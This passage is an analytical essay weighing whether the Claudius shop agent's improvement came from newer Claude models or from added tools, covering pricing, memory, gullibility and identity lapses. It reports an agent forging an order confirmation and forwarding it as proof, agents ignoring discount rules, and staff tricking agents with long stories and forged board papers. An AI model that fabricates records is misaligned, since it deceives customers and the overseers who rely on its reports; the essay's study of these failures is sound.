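Or perhaps either change alone would have left 18 bad sales, because the old model would have ignored a required price check and the new model would have had no costs to look at. Each change would then have prevented two bad sales by itself, and combining them would have prevented another 12, so most of the credit would belong to the combination. The shop's published results are consistent with both explanations.

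### Did the old model ever have the new tools?

In its report of 27 June 2025, Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs had improved Claudius's tools since phase one, "making it more reliable", but did not say which model was running the shop by then. If it was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the remark is evidence that better tools helped the old model.

Anthropic's phase-one chart ends on 17 April, and Sonnet 4 came out five weeks later, on 22 May. The Decoder describes heavy losses on the weekly profit chart in both April and May, so the shop was still trading in between. Unless Anthropic gave Claudius an unreleased model, 3.7 Sonnet was probably running the shop throughout those five weeks.

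But Anthropic does not say when it added the tools. If Claudius had them by early May, the old model kept losing money with them, although it may have become more reliable in other ways, such as answering customers correctly. If Claudius got them in June, Sonnet 4 may already have replaced the old model and produced some of the reliability that Anthropic credited to the tools.

Unless the model and the tools changed on the same day, the shop ran for some time with only one of them upgraded. It is unclear when that period began and ended, because Andon Labs added tools gradually. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution in summer 2025 that the agents had a memory system, which gave them background on the person they were chatting with. He didn't say when it was added, so Claudius may have had it before phase one ended.

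Some of Andon Labs' other shops come close to combining a new model with weak tooling. The agent that sold a Cybertruck for $1 was running on Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Andon Labs says its agents received a scheduled daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, much like the "structured reflection" Anthropic had recommended in June. So neither a newer model nor daily reflection was enough to prevent terrible prices. The published excerpts do not show whether this agent had to research a price before quoting it, the procedure Anthropic later praised.

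In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Andon Labs replaced the model and added the supervisor at the same time, according to the newspaper's article as reprinted by To Vima, so the trial can't separate their effects. Andon Labs had both versions of Claude available there and could have tested the two missing combinations in two more weeks, one with Sonnet 4.5 in the old set-up and one with 3.7 Sonnet in the new.

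### The case for the tooling

Anthropic counted required procedures among its most effective changes in December 2025, and the results look like what those procedures would produce. Claudius began to quote higher prices and longer waits. A better model might have guessed more cautiously, but it could not have known a supplier's current delivery time without looking it up. Showing Claudius what it had paid for each item addresses the problem of selling at a loss just as directly.

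Anthropic had also predicted in June that better tools and prompts would help. This is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but Anthropic hedged the prediction by naming smarter models and better long-context handling as another route to improvement.

A newer model would probably not have come up with the missing tools by itself. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that models were still "very bad" at understanding which tools they need. When Andon Labs let models build their own tools for a business like the simulated one, the models tended to produce complicated inventory systems with unnecessary parts instead of starting small and improving from there.

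### The case for the model

Andon Labs' founders give the model more of the credit. Backlund said that Claudius and Seymour Cash worked together better on the latest Sonnet, and that Claudius needed less correction because it quoted too-low prices less often. Petersson blamed Claudius's early generosity on its training as an assistant and said newer models had changed in this respect.

Anthropic makes the models and Andon Labs built the tools, so each company is crediting the other's work, which makes both accounts a little more believable. Both could also be right, because they cover different periods. Anthropic compared phase one with late 2025, while Backlund compared earlier models with the one in use in 2026.

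Backlund's comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect either, because by then the agents had separate jobs and could buy from Amazon. He said they had "split up" the work, which doesn't make clear whether the agents or Andon Labs assigned the jobs. If the agents did, the newer model deserves the credit, but if Andon Labs did, the improvement came at least partly from the tooling.

Cases where the agent had the right information and still chose badly are better evidence that the model matters. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent in one of the real shops that wanted five items at about $500 each but had only about $1,600. When the purchase failed, it bought three, which left it with roughly $100. The tools had correctly shown that it was short of money. Either a spending limit or better judgement would have prevented the purchase.

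Andon Labs also ran a vending machine at Elon Musk's company xAI, using xAI's Grok model. Petersson said Grok was harder to talk out of its instructions than Claude, so people there may have made more sophisticated attempts. This was his impression and he gave no figures, and the two shops had different customers. Andon Labs' simulation controls for such differences by changing only the model. In the simulation, newer Claude models last longer and differ in temperament. Сизов described Opus 5 as ruthless.

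### What else could explain the improvement?

Other things at the shop also changed between the two phases. Factors that stayed the same, such as the customers being Anthropic employees, cannot explain why the second phase went better.

Anthropic's staff became less interested in pressing Claudius for deals, which would reduce discounts even if the agent were just as easy to persuade. In the newsroom, where the customers were new and eager, both versions ended up giving everything away. But Anthropic says its employees had largely moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. Boredom with discounts therefore poorly explains any change in gullibility, and it cannot explain more accurate delivery times.

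Prompts are part of the tooling, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the model that follows them. Anthropic says better prompts helped reduce unwise discounts, but in August 2025 Andon Labs' agents were still giving discounts that their instructions expressly prohibited. The same instruction might work on Sonnet 4.5 and fail on an older model. Anthropic and Andon Labs could also rewrite a prompt whenever something embarrassing happened, so later versions benefited from months of corrections.

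Custom merchandise could raise the shop's average profit margin even if Claudius priced snacks no better than before. Suppose that snacks made no profit and merchandise had a margin of 40 per cent. If merchandise rose from none of the sales to half of them, the overall margin would rise from zero to 20 per cent with every snack price unchanged. Clothius, the agent that handled merchandise, was part of the added tooling, so its profits count in the tooling's favour, but they aren't evidence that Claudius had become more coherent.

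People intervened in both phases, so human help could explain the improvement only if they intervened more often or more effectively later on. Neither company has published a count of interventions. The help clearly affected the results, though, because a profit chart doesn't show losses that people prevented, whichever model proposed the purchase. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that staff reviewed large purchases and would not go along with something like a $6,000 titanium cube.

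One incident from August 2025 shows how much an agent could depend on this help. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and for a while they did not respond to customers' refund requests. The CEO agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote in capital letters in its reasoning about a "nuclear" payment crisis and the annihilation of its empire. It also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. By its own account, it had been waiting a little over 30 minutes. A newer model and a supervisor did not keep this shop steady without human help, and the agent used the note-taking tool to record its panic.

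### Pricing

The required check explains why Claudius started to quote both higher prices and longer waits, and none of these rival causes explains both. The tooling is therefore the best explanation for the more realistic quotes in 2025. The model may have contributed too, since the run of profitable weeks began in October, just after the release of Sonnet 4.5. The procedure also only worked if Claudius followed it, and a newer model may have done so more reliably.

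In December, Anthropic joked that a cynic might question the international expansion of a business that could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The later progress that Backlund described is more likely to come from the model, because Claudius already had the cost display and the required check by then. But prompts and tools kept changing in 2026, and Backlund gave no figures.

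### Memory

Anthropic called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in phase one. Tools have an obvious advantage over a newer model here, because a customer database keeps an order for as long as the shop needs it, while the records from months of trading would overflow even a larger context window.

Nobody has published the number of forgotten orders, so it is unknown how much the newer model or the added tooling helped. Vendo, which probably ran on a recent Claude model, still lost track of orders when it had too many at once. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson told an audience member at Fortune's conference that the agents do better when the operation is simpler. Some of the apparent differences between versions may therefore come from how busy they were.

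False records are a separate problem, and more tools can make them worse. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent had assured a customer an order was on its way when it had not contacted the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent wrote a fake one, emailed it to itself and forwarded it as proof. Backlund did not name the model. A rule requiring a confirmation email would not have caught this, because the agent could produce the email. The shop would need a record that comes directly from the supplier and cannot be edited by the agent.

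### Gullibility

By December 2025, there was little improvement to credit to either the newer model or the added tooling. Anthropic wrote that the eagerness to please it had seen in phase one still made Claudius an easy target for staff trying to trick it. In August, Andon Labs had reported that one of its agents, whose model it did not name, created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

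Claude seems to have been much easier to fool in long conversations. Backlund recalled in summer 2025 that it usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, but always ended up believing a story that someone built up over ten or more.

Tooling can stop specific frauds. Software can tell two people with the same name apart, and a human can refuse to approve a $5 laptop. But no tool can check every story a customer might invent. Broader progress would have to come from a model that keeps questioning customers' claims through a long conversation, or from limits the agent cannot change, such as a minimum price. In the newsroom, the version running on Sonnet 4.5 refused price cuts for a while, but it too gave everything away after a reporter produced forged board papers.

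### Identity claims

The blazer episode is the hardest lapse to explain by comparing versions, because it happened only once. If such episodes occur at random, one in a month is compatible with underlying rates from about one every 40 months to more than five a month, using the standard 95 per cent range.

If lapses occurred independently, once every six months on average, and neither the new model nor the new tools made any difference, the chance of a six-month period with no lapse would be e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. A shop that had not improved would therefore quite often appear to have improved.

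A longer period without episodes would make it more likely that something had ended them, but however long it lasted, it would not show whether that was the newer model or the tooling, because it would be equally likely in either case. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely at the start: the model ended the episodes, the tooling ended them, or neither did and they still occur twice a year on average. Six months without an episode are certain if either change worked and have a 37 per cent chance if neither did. After six such months, the probabilities would be 42 per cent for the model, 42 per cent for the tooling and 16 per cent for neither. After 18, they would be 49, 49 and 2 per cent.

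Claudius may also have had smaller lapses of this kind. Its story about meeting a friend at a snack conference implies that it had been there in person, but Backlund gave no date for the story. If Claudius told it after the tools had improved but before Sonnet 4 took over, it would be evidence that better tools were not enough. If it came from Sonnet 4, it would be evidence against crediting the newer model. The newsroom remark about leaving cash beside the machine does not settle the question, because it probably came from the old model with the old tools.

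To separate the two explanations, Andon Labs would have to run the combinations of model and tools that are missing from the table. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged two episodes a year, it would have to run the shop with the new tools for 18 months without an episode before the chance of that happening by luck fell to 5 per cent. Eighteen copies of the shop running for a month each would provide the same amount of trading. Much shorter runs might miss an episode that takes time to develop, since Claudius had been trading for more than two weeks before it first mentioned Sarah.
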